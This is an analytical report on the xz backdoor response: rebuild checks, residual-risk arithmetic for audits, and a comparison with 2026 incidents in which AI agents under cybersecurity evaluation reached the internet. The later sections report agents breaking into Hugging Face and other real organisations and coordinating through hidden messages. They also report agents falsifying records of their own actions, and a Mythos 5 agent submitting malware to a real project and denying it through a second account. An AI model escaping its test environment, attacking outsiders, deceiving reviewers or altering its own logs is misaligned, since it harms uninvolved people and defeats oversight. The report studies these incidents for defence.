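On 29 March Russ Allbery, a Debian developer, wrote to the project's mailing list that the big open question was what the backdoor did. If it attacked only the SSH server, fewer systems might have been compromised, but other programs also load liblzma.

Debian's own build machines could have run the backdoored library. They compile packages inside chroots, directories that each serve as a small separate system, and some of these contained Debian's unstable version. A chroot is also a weak barrier against a program with administrator rights. Blank complained on 31 March that Debian's system administrators trusted all 100,000 packages to run with such rights on the build machines, without the stronger separation that containers provide. As a result, he wrote, "we don't even know if the buildd hosts are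 untampered". One of the administrators conceded that this was perhaps "not that good" and that the team might need to change its priorities.

Debian had to coordinate several teams of volunteers, so it opened a public tracker, *Xz 2024 Incident*, with a label for each team's tasks. The tracker also had a short guide to trying the attack on a test server.

Debian also delayed its next stable update. Linuxiac's *Debian Decided to Postpone the 12.6 Release* gives the planned date as 6 April. In the project's announcement, Norwood said Debian knew of no affected stable version but was still investigating the effects on its archive. The delay makes sense if the concern was the build machines, because they also compiled packages for users of the stable edition.

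### Building the same packages again

Philipp Kern suggested testing the build machines without examining them, by rebuilding packages on another computer and comparing the results with the packages in Debian's archive. If a build is reproducible, the same source and tools always produce a bit-for-bit identical package, so the two would differ if an intruder had made Debian's machine insert something.

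Within eleven hours of the disclosure, Cascadian (2024) reported in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates* that he had rebuilt eleven recent security updates for Debian's stable edition, including the file server Samba and the web proxy Squid. He had also rebuilt the emergency xz package in unstable. All twelve builds were identical to Debian's. One more was still running, and he had not tried the web browsers Chromium and Firefox or the mail program Thunderbird because they need a lot of time and disk space. He published his build logs so others could check his work.

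For each of the twelve packages, a match meant either that neither machine had altered it or that both had altered it in the same way. The second was unlikely if the machines had nothing suspicious in common. But Cascadian warned that his machine had built software with packages from unstable over the previous two months, so it might have run the backdoored xz too. If the library contained hidden code that tampered with builds, it could have changed both copies identically, and they would still have matched. The test was much better at detecting an intruder who had used the backdoor to log in to one of Debian's machines, because that intruder would have had to break into Cascadian's as well to make the copies match.

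The emergency xz package had a similar problem. To reproduce it exactly, Cascadian had to recreate the set of tools Debian had used, which took some trial and error with old package versions. Building xz requires packages that themselves require xz, and the copy involved may have been the backdoored 5.6.0. To remove this doubt, someone would have had to build the package with a clean xz and explain any difference in the result. A cleaner computer would not have removed it, because the test depends on using the same tools.

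An identical rebuild also can't show that the source is safe. If Cascadian had rebuilt the backdoored package from Tan's tarball under the right conditions, he should have got an identical backdoored package. Malka's comparison of the tarball with the repository is meant to find that kind of problem in the source, whereas Cascadian rebuilt the same source on a different machine.

The twelve packages were also a very small sample. They are good evidence that no intruder altered everything Debian's machines built, but weak evidence that no intruder altered a single chosen target. The browsers would have been attractive targets because so many people use them to open material from strangers. An intruder could also have stolen a key or other secret from a build machine without changing any package.

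Still, Debian's security team found the test useful enough to ask for more. In *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*, Bonaccorso (2024) asked Cascadian, as "extra paranoia", to check an update of util-linux, a set of basic system tools, before its release. He had supplied the compiled packages and signed records of how Debian had built them. Cascadian replied on the Reproducible Builds mailing list that the records were very useful, but that he also needed the source.

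### How much did people throw away?

Other projects reset or rebuilt systems without first finding evidence of tampering. What they discarded depended mainly on what an intruder could have reached from the affected machine.

| Who and when | What had run the bad version | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sourceware, 29 March | Three test containers without SSH | Reset the containers |
| A compile farm, 30 March | A shared Arch Linux machine | Upgraded xz, checked the logs and restarted |
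| Ubuntu, by 3 April | Possibly some builds for version 24.04 | Deleted every package built since 26 February and rebuilt them all on new systems |
| Progress Linux, from 30 March | Its Git server and main package server | Wiped machines, replaced keys and began rebuilding everything |

Sourceware hosts the development of the GCC compiler and other basic tools, so tampering there could have spread widely. Less than five hours after the disclosure, *Security warning about xz library compromise* (Wielaard, 2024) reported that Sourceware's main servers were unaffected. Only three containers, which tested software on development versions of Debian, Fedora and openSUSE, needed resetting. They ran on isolated virtual machines, on different hardware from the main servers and backups. An intruder would have had no SSH server to log in through and could have reached little else from the containers,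 so it was reasonable to do no more than reset them.

The compile farm lends computers to free-software developers to build and test programs. According to the cfarm-users mailing list's *CVE-2024-3094 (compromised xz-utils / liblzma)* (2024), nobody was logged in when the administrator upgraded the machine, and the logs showed no sign of a break-in. Logs are weak evidence, because an intruder with full control can edit them. Stronger evidence is that Arch's SSH server does not load liblzma, so the known backdoor could not have worked there.

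The backdoored library had reached only Ubuntu's staging area, but other packages could have used it there while they were being compiled. Ubuntu explained that the links between packages were too complex to rule this out case by case, so it chose which packages to replace by date. Zemczak (2024), in *Noble Numbat Beta milestone delayed (xz/liblzma security update)*, announced on 3 April that the beta would come out on 11 April, a week late. Replacing every package in doubt went much further than Cascadian's sample and did not need reproducible builds, but it did not by itself reveal whether any of the old packages had been compromised.

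Rebuilding everything takes a lot of computing even when it is automated. On NixOS, a change to xz forces a rebuild of the standard tools that compile almost everything else. After the project reverted to an older xz, a participant on NixOS Discourse counted about 220,000 packages queued across four types of system.

Progress Linux, a small distribution based on Debian, was the most cautious. Its *A backdoor in xz-utils (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024) reports that the developers locked down all their systems on 30 March, then audited the affected machines, the Git repositories and the packages. They found no sign of a break-in, but one of the affected servers had held a key for signing packages. An intruder who had obtained both the key and its passphrase could have signed packages that users' computers would accept as genuine. The developers decided to treat all systems and data as compromised.

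On 31 March the developers set up a new computer with no network connection and began wiping the first server. The next day they created new signing and login keys on the isolated computer. They then set up a build machine, a temporary Git server and a temporary package server, and finished rebuilding the stable packages on 8 April. The page also lists many undated steps, apparently still to be done, such as rebuilding packages for other processors and older editions. The developers still had to get their new keys to users through Debian.

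Progress Linux calls this the only way to be "completely sure", which is too strong. The new keys did address the possibility that the old ones had been stolen, which comparing packages could not have ruled out. But the developers presumably installed their new machines from Debian's packages, so they still relied on Debian's build machines. Rebuilding from Git also reproduces any flaw that their audit of the source missed.

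### Docker images with the backdoor in 2025

Some copies were still online more than a year later. Docker runs programs in containers, each started from an image containing the files it needs. People publish images on Docker Hub and build new ones on top of existing ones, so a bad file in a base image can end up in many others.

Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (August 2025) reported twelve Debian images on Docker Hub that still contained the backdoor. Ten had labels dated 11 March 2024, when Debian's testing and unstable branches both had the backdoored version. Binarly came across the images while trying out its detection tools on almost 15 terabytes of images it had collected for another purpose.

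It then looked for images built on top of these twelve and listed 24 entries. In four of them, the affected image was the publisher's latest. The names of at least two (github-runner and jenkins-builder) suggest they were meant for automated software builds, so a leftover copy could have raised the question about build machines again.

The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub holds nearly 12 million repositories and can't list all the images that use a given base, so Binarly chose likely repositories by hand and with web searches. It did not look for images built on top of the 24, and it searched only for Debian images, because Debian keeps its old ones on Docker Hub.

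Binarly asked Debian's cloud team on 6 August to remove the ten labelled images. According to Debian Bug Tracking System's *Bug#1110476* (2025), a team member closed the request within 15 minutes because a different group maintains the Docker images. That group decided to keep them. In It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub*, Tianon Gravi of Debian explains that there were very few ways to attack them. The images were also very old and, as development versions, had never been suitable for real use.

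Binarly agreed that an attacker would need the backdoor's private key and a network connection to a container running an SSH server, but it still considered leaving a backdoor publicly available a significant risk. Gravi's assessment of the danger seems right, since few containers run an SSH server. His argument that nobody should use such images is weaker, because Binarly had found people who had built on them. Deleting the originals would have stopped others from doing so, though it would not have removed the copies inside images already built on them.

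### Debian's unfinished tasks

A 2025 copy of the task list kept by the Debian FTP Team, which manages Debian's archive, shows twelve tasks for the incident, six closed and six still open:

- withdraw the cloud images that Vandegrift had identified
- withdraw cloud images from Azure
- withdraw packages from snapshot.debian.org, which stores old versions
- replace the virtual machines for piuparts, a tool that tests whether packages install and uninstall cleanly
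- consider going back to an even older xz
- hold a meeting in person to discuss the response

A task can stay open on the list after it has been done or is no longer needed. Debian had no need for an older xz once it packaged the clean version 5.6.2 in June 2024, but nobody had closed the task that called for one. An outsider therefore can't tell from the list whether the bad cloud images are gone. Keeping the old packages on snapshot.debian.org is also useful, at least for investigators, because repeating a build from March 2024 exactly requires the versions that Debian used then, including the bad ones.

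A discussion of how Debian had coped led to a proposal for a meeting. In Debian's *in-person debrief*, a developer writing as aurel32 says that "we are not ready" for a backdoor in a key package, and that Debian should prepare for a case with worse consequences. Another developer had suggested holding the meeting at a small Debian conference in Berlin.

On 23 November 2025, Richard Lewis asked on a Debian mailing list whether anyone had written up the project's response and what it had learned. The only reply pointed him to a link in Wikipedia's article on the backdoor. Lewis answered that the link was about fixing the specific vulnerability, while the overall response had "involved lots of people doing lots of things".

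## How much could the audit have missed?

Collin marked most of Tan's commits "OK". The value of that verdict depends on how often he would have missed a flaw that Tan had planted. Nobody has measured this, but there is some evidence in Collin's own record, in the faults that people have since found in XZ Utils, and in a similar review of suspect Linux patches in 2021.

### Reviewing his own decisions

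Collin was not an independent reviewer. He had committed Tan's early patches, discussed many of the later ones with him, and approved some that were wrong. According to his notes on Tukaani, the January 2023 change to the file-name suffix check was merged from a branch only after he gave permission. That change contained the regression that survived for ten months. People who check their own earlier decisions may prefer to find that they were right, and they tend to repeat their original assumptions about the code.

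Suspicion helped Collin notice more on the second reading. He had apparently copied the sabotaged Landlock commit in February 2024 without noticing the stray full stop, but he found it within a day of the disclosure.

Collin also knew the code better than anyone else. In one commit from January 2023, Tan had combined several of Collin's edits and their commit messages. Collin could tell that Tan had edited the text because he would have formatted the bullet points differently. An outside reviewer would have been more independent but would have lacked this background.

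Many outsiders read the code in the spring of 2024, and some of them distrusted Collin too. None reported another planted flaw in XZ Utils. But most were following particular leads, such as the backdoor, ifunc or the odd time zones, and they didn't publish lists of the commits they had read. It's therefore unclear how many of them, if any, read an unremarkable change to a test program from 2022.

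The saying that with enough eyes on the code, all bugs are shallow depends on people actually reading the code. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a meeting of twelve people from six US government agencies, where one participant said that in practice no one is really reviewing open-source code. That is one person's opinion, and xz had far more readers than usual in 2024, but it is a good reason not to count potential readers as actual ones.

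Developers of the openSUSE distribution used a shared page, *XZ backdoor brainstorming*, to collect ideas for preventing another such attack. The first was to register all open-source developers with their passports, which several people thought illegal or useless. Jan Zerebecki suggested concentrating on reviewing code after it is merged, because several people who do not trust one another can each repeat the review. An attacker who wrote the code might also control one reviewer, but would find it much harder to control all of them.

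Collin's notes make the audit easier to repeat because they group related commits and include some of his commands. A second reviewer should still write down a verdict before looking at Collin's, since an "OK" from the person who knows the code best is hard to ignore. Zerebecki also wanted reviewers to sign what they had checked, so that if one of them later turned out to be compromised, the others would know which code to reread.

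### What a clean review leaves

The chance that a planted flaw remains after a clean review (the residual risk) depends on the probability, before the review, that a flaw exists (the prior) and the probability that the review finds a flaw if one exists (the detection rate).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prior is 20% and the detection rate is 70%. Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 contain a flaw. The review finds 140 of these and misses 60. The other 800 cases have no flaw, so 860 reviews come back clean, and 60 of those are wrong:

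60 / 860 ≈ 7%

If the prior probability of a planted flaw is p and the audit would detect it with probability d, the probability that the code contains a flaw after the audit finds none is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). This assumes that the code contains at most one flaw and that the reviewer never mistakes sound code for a planted flaw.

| Prior | Detection rate 30% | Detection rate 70% | Detection rate 90% |
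|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 15% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 23% | 9% |

All the figures in the table are illustrative. A weak review barely changes the risk, and the prior matters as much as the quality of the reading. People could reasonably disagree about the prior for Tan. He had planted a backdoor, sabotaged a sandbox check and weakened a filter in libarchive, so he was willing to do harm in more than one place. But every extra flaw would have increased the risk that someone noticed him before the backdoor was ready.

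The detection rate is even harder to guess. Freund's report led Collin to the backdoor's files, so finding them was not much of a test. Finding the dot in the build file was a better test, but one success is very weak evidence because any flaws Collin missed are unknown. A misplaced dot is also easier to see than a buffer that is one byte too small.

A second review with the same 70% detection rate would reduce the residual risk from 7% to about 2% if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. If the second reviewer found only a fifth of what the first had missed, the risk would still be almost 6%.

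### Two reviewers and what neither can see

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish they catch a second time.

Suppose again for illustration that one reviewer finds 12 faults and another, working separately, finds 10, and that 8 of these are the same. The first reviewer therefore found 8 of the second one's 10 faults, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. If 12 faults are 80% of the total, there are 15 in all:

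12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the two reviewers found 14 different faults (12 + 10 − 8), which leaves one unseen.

With such small numbers, the result is very uncertain. If the reviewers had shared only 6 findings, the estimate would have been 20 faults, with 4 of them unseen. The method also assumes that every fault is about equally easy to find, and that a fault found by one reviewer is no more likely to be found by the other. But reviewers tend to notice the same obvious faults and overlook the same obscure ones, so their findings overlap more than the method assumes and the estimate is too low.

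Suppose the code contains five more faults, in files that neither reviewer opens. The reviewers' findings and the estimate of 15 would not change, but the true total would be 20, with six faults unseen instead of one. An attacker would try to put a flaw in one of those unopened files.

Such shared blind spots are common. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant at an industry meeting in March 2025 as saying that "build scripts is where everyone has blind spots". Tools that trace calls between functions don't work on those scripts, and Tan hid the backdoor's trigger in one. On the openSUSE page, Filippo Bonazzi called it "trivially and shockingly easy" to hide changes in merge commits, which join two lines of development. Git's usual listing of changes omits the contents of such commits unless the reader asks for them, so two reviewers who rely on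 it would both miss changes hidden there.

Automated tests can also be unable to detect some errors. OSS-Fuzz had been testing XZ Utils for years when Harri K. Koskinen reported a serious memory error in the threaded decoder. In the April 2025 announcement, Sam James of Gentoo explained that there was no test program for that decoder. Even if there had been, it would probably have used a shared function that fed data to the library in a way that could never trigger the error. The detection rate for this error was therefore zero, and years of clean test results were no evidence that it was absent. Collin has since changed the tests so that they can find it.

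Another automated check may not help for long. When Bonazzi proposed inspecting the binary files in software packages, Johannes Segitz replied that this would be difficult on a large scale without automation, but that "once it's automated it won't help anymore". He presumably meant that attackers could run the same check and adjust their files until they passed. A check that attackers can't see or repeat could still help, but most open-source tools are public.

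### Planting faults to test the reviewers

An organisation can measure the reviewers' detection rate by having someone else plant a known number of faults in a private copy of the code. The reviewers then examine that copy without knowing where the faults are. If they find 14 of 20, the measured detection rate is 70%.

Twenty planted faults still give only a rough estimate. By a standard calculation, finding 14 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate between about 48% and 85%. With the earlier 20% prior, the residual risk would then be between about 4% and 12%. The range is wide, but it comes from measuring these reviewers on this code. The test can also show where the reviewers are weak. If both miss a planted fault in a build script, that reveals a shared blind spot that comparing their findings could not.

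The test faults must resemble the flaws people worry about, since any reviewer would catch obvious typing errors. Real faults from the project's past are better, as long as the reviewers don't already know them. The private copy must stay separate from the code the project releases, or a forgotten test fault could reach users.

Collin was hurrying to release a clean version, and he and his few helpers did not have time for a test like this. An organisation that expects to need such an audit could run the test in advance.

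### The University of Minnesota patches

Researchers at the University of Minnesota had tried something similar on the Linux kernel, but without telling its developers. They were studying "hypocrite commits", changes that look useful but introduce a flaw. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* notes that the university's patches included intentional and unintentional errors. According to LWN, the researchers' own summary of the hypocrite-commit project lists only five patches.

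In 2021 the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked others to stop accepting patches from the University of Minnesota and to review everything it had contributed before. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which represents kernel developers, reported on 5 May that it had reviewed all known earlier commits by the researchers who wrote the university's papers. It found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

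Reviewers stopped all five flawed patches, but five are too few to establish a perfect detection rate. Reviewers who caught only 55% of flawed patches would still stop all five about one time in twenty. Developers also reject patches for reasons unrelated to any hidden flaw.

The re-review of the university's other work was a better parallel to the xz audit. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* quotes the researchers as saying that developers were reverting and re-evaluating 190 other patches. The researchers insisted that these patches addressed real bugs and, as far as they could tell, were all correct when submitted. The Board had said early on that the university's recent patches appeared to be in good faith.

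More than 80 developers helped with the review and the repairs. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* cites 37 reverted patches out of more than 150. Depending on which total is right, developers reverted about a fifth to a quarter of the patches and kept more than a hundred. A revert did not mean that reviewers had found bad faith. Kroah-Hartman said that the developers had made the correct changes alongside the reverts, so that the kernel did not lose genuine fixes.

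If most of the reverted patches really were faulty, reviewers who reread a large body of honest work with suspicion should expect to find many mistakes, and the fifteen to twenty entries in Collin's notes that record mistakes by Tan are unremarkable. More than 80 developers reviewed fewer than 200 kernel patches, while Collin reviewed several hundred commits mostly by himself.

Even that review began from an incomplete list. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) pointed out that the Board had missed one email address. A visiting student had used a personal account to send four patches for bugs that a tool had found. The university could fill this gap because it was cooperating, but Tan was not available to tell anyone which other names he had used.

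### Faults found in XZ Utils since the audit

People have kept examining XZ Utils, and Debian's *Information on source package xz-utils* lists four security faults that became public after the backdoor. Such a fault shows that the audit missed something only if Tan wrote the faulty code and Collin had approved it.

| Fault | Fixed in version | Who wrote the faulty code | Among the commits Collin audited? |
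|---|---|---|---|
| Misread file names on Windows (CVE-2024-47611) | 5.6.3 | Not stated | Not established |
| Memory released too early by the threaded decoder (CVE-2025-31115) | 5.8.1 | Collin | No |
| Buffer overflow after reading an empty index (CVE-2026-34743) | 5.8.3 | Not stated, but it predates Tan | No |
| Invalid memory write when a program reuses a decoder after running out of memory (GHSA-5qpq-xqfv-j9pg) | 5.8.4 | Not stated | Not established |

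A bug in the threaded decoder is the clearest example of what the audit could have missed. In *liblzma*, the commit message for the repair, Collin (2025) says that his own large changes to a patch by Sebastian Andrzej Siewior introduced the bug. The code was already in use for testing by October 2022, two months before the period Collin's audit notes cover.

The empty-index fault is even older. Collin (2026), in *liblzma*, says it predates version 5.0.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-34743* provides independent evidence of the fault's age, since Debian had to repair its package of version 5.2.5, which contains none of Tan's commits.

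Nobody has publicly said who wrote the code behind the other two. The Windows fault may not have an author in the usual sense, because it was a missing precaution. When a file name contains characters that the system's older character set lacks, Windows replaces them with similar-looking ones, some of which change the meaning of a command, according to Debian's *CVE-2024-47611*. The repair makes the programs use a character set that avoids the replacement. The project's advisory on Tukaani credits Orange Tsai and splitline of the security company DEVCORE with the discovery.

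In *XZ Utils 5.8.4 and a security fix*, Collin (2026) says only that the September 2026 fault affects version 5.8.3 and older. He also fixed it in the 5.2 branch, but that doesn't rule out Tan as the source, because the branch includes some of Tan's work from version 5.2.6 onwards. Checking whether 5.2.5 has the same fault could narrow the question.

After two and a half years, nobody has traced any of the four faults to Tan. This is mildly reassuring, because the researchers who found them would have had a good chance of finding a planted memory error too. But the empty-index fault was in every stable release until 2026, which shows how long a flaw in this library can go unnoticed.

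That fault was also close to the audited work, since the overflow happens in lzma_index_append(), the function to which Tan had added a missing overflow check in August 2023. Collin reread that change in 2024, but nobody noticed the older fault in the same function until the security company Cantina found it with an AI agent, as Collin (2026) reports in *XZ Utils 5.8.3 and a security fix*.

To see the bug, a reader had to follow a number from one function to another. When the library read an index with no entries, it stored zero as the amount of space to reserve. If a program then added an entry, lzma_index_append() reserved too little memory. According to the Tukaani advisory, probably no real program does this, because programs normally have no reason to add entries to an index they have just read.

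Collin was auditing only Tan's changes, so this fault was outside the scope of his audit. But a contributor who knew about such a fault could make it dangerous without writing any faulty code, for example by adding a feature that appended entries to an existing index. A reviewer who looked only at the new code would find it correct, since the two functions are supposed to work together.

### When a mistake looks like sabotage

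The threaded decoder could free a block of memory while another part of the program was still writing to it. Debian bug report 1068024 had raised the concern that Tan had hidden flaws of this kind. If Tan's name had been on the decoder, few people would have believed that the flaw was an accident, and James had to stress in his announcement that it was unrelated to Tan.

The code alone can't show whether a flaw was deliberate, because an attacker can copy the mistakes that honest programmers make. A participant in the meeting that Hamer and colleagues describe thought the best way to write a malicious commit was to take an example from the public catalogue of common weaknesses, because the author could call it a well-known mistake if someone noticed. Participants in the industry meeting also found it hard to tell bugs from malice, according to Lin and colleagues. One argued that intent is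 hard to judge from a single commit but easier to judge from all of a person's commits over time. Deliberately obscured code is an exception, because it is suspicious even before anyone works out what it does.

The author's intent made little difference to repairing libarchive's filter or the Landlock check, but it matters a great deal for deciding how long to keep looking. An honest mistake suggests that the author may have made others, but those are no more likely to be useful to an attacker than anyone else's. A planted flaw makes other planted flaws more likely, because it shows that the author was willing to plant them. Suppose that finding one raises the probability of another from 20% to 50%. If reviewers who would catch such a flaw 70% of the time then found nothing, the chance that one remained would be 23% instead of 7%. To get back to 7%, they would need a detection rate of about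 92%.

A third reviewer would probably need different methods to find what the first two missed, because someone reading the same files in the same way would overlook many of the same things. For xz, that would mean starting with the parts that Collin's notes leave out, such as Tan's code from before December 2022 and the .github directory.

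## What have AI developers done when they had to search a model's past actions?

Reviewers had little more than Tan's commits, emails and releases to reconstruct what he had done. AI developers often have more evidence because they can store a transcript of each run, which includes the instructions, the system's replies and the commands it ran. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) searched such transcripts after AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on a computer, had attacked real organisations.

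Most of these attacks happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers switch off some protections to measure how well a model can break into computers. The developers searched for break-ins and similar conduct, whereas Collin had looked for faults in work his project already used.

### Three months of records at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running such an evaluation on two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they got online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

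In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the evaluation. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

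OpenAI's investigators also traced what agents had done before the attack. They relied partly on an internal store of software packages, where agents had been leaving each other messages. The earliest known agent-written file there dates from 20 April, three months before the discovery. The first request for help followed on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet.

OpenAI's staff had noticed some of this at the time. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported agents scanning the research network. The staff on call linked the scan to an evaluation but advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found signs that an intruder had taken full control of the package store. They preserved its contents and put a rebuilt version online, and the evaluations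 resumed on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. The records existed, but nobody had connected them. In the xz case, similarly, Valgrind reported errors for more than three weeks before Freund connected them with slow logins.

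OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is a weak test of the system, because OpenAI expanded it after learning what the attack looked like.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents behaved. Two came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

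The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI chose the period they studied, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say a note marks any removal that was important to their conclusions. The agreed questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training, so OpenAI's account is the only source for most of what happened between April and June.

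At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection provides little evidence about agents that misbehaved in other ways. For the researchers' third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple text search for use of the message board. Some of these were already in the first set.

To check how complete their material was, Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimate from the result that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records, so each can reveal gaps in the other. But the check could not reveal agents that had never used the board.

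In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of such falsification, but could not rule out subtler changes. Git's commit identifiers gave Collin better protection against altered records.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the researchers could read only short parts themselves. They left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they say they cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them.

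One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR wants outside investigators to look for causes in a model's training too, and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In six days, the review established much of what the agents did in one week of July, but it left open whether they had behaved like this elsewhere.

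### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

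The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. The instructions for each run had said that there was no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, the connection was open. Three versions of Claude were involved:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
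- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent then used to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic sent notifications to Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its findings. It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. About a month later, it was still planning that review.

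About one run in 23,500 contained a break-in, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic could find them within two days because it knew to look for contact with computers outside the test. A reviewer looking for a planted flaw usually has no such sign to search for.

Anthropic does not estimate how many incidents the search might have missed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* mentions that in September Anthropic revealed a fourth case of its agents entering other organisations' systems without authorisation. The July search missed this case if it was among the 141,006 runs, or was too narrow if the case happened before July in some other kind of run.

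### An agent that tried to get malicious code accepted

The incident most like the xz attack took place at AISI, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the evaluation within an hour. Over the following days, they searched all 122 runs of the exercise with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them.

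The actions had begun on 25 July, so they went unnoticed for three days at most. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against using these numbers to compare the two models, because AISI has not shown that it tested them under the same conditions.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated company network. It wrongly concluded that it could get in by infecting myNetwork, a real open-source project with no connection to the test, and proposed a change containing hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, read the change and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account to claim that a review of the code had found nothing wrong.

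Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI system. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request without accepting the change.

| | Jia Tan | The agent running Mythos 5 |
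|---|---|---|
| Time | Two years and four months from first patch to backdoored release | 34 hours |
| Position in the project | Co-maintainer who could accept his own changes | Stranger with a new account |
| Cover | Test files for a real feature, after years of useful work | A working bug fix in the same change |
| Other identities | Several accounts, probably invented, that pressed for his promotion and for his release | One account that vouched for the code |
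| Response to suspicion | Blamed a compiler quirk and replaced the files | Denied it and rewrote the history of its proposal |
| Discovery | Freund investigated slow logins after the release | Demir read the code before anyone accepted it |

The agent used several of Tan's methods but did not try to earn trust first. Demir had to judge one proposal from a stranger, which is much easier than finding a fault among hundreds of changes by a respected colleague. His success is therefore good evidence that reading newcomers' code works, but it only weakly suggests that the same kind of review would catch a trusted contributor. AISI says that even here, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

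AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people affected. It also suspended four models across the organisation, although it attributed none of the 19 actions to two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 5. GitHub had also acted broadly when it suspended both Collin and Tan, but AISI could still read the transcripts while the models were suspended.

AISI also found that an agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used them. This complicates any search that examines one run at a time. An investigator who started from an account name would have had to establish which agents had used it and when. AISI published its first report on 4 August and said it was checking past evaluations for similar behaviour and arranging an outside review with METR.

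### The RubyGems attack that outsiders traced

RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language, was attacked in May 2026. At the time, Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported hundreds of malicious packages and did not name an attacker. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* later put the total at more than 2,000. RubyGems blocked new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 packages, but another 88 had appeared by 18 June, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*.

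Four months after the attack, researchers from the non-profit Nightingale Collective linked it to OpenAI's agents. They had no access to OpenAI's transcripts, so they worked from what the agents had left in public. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field, which is weak evidence because anyone can type those letters. But the agents had also used the same methods to fetch 49 of the same files as agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki. OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

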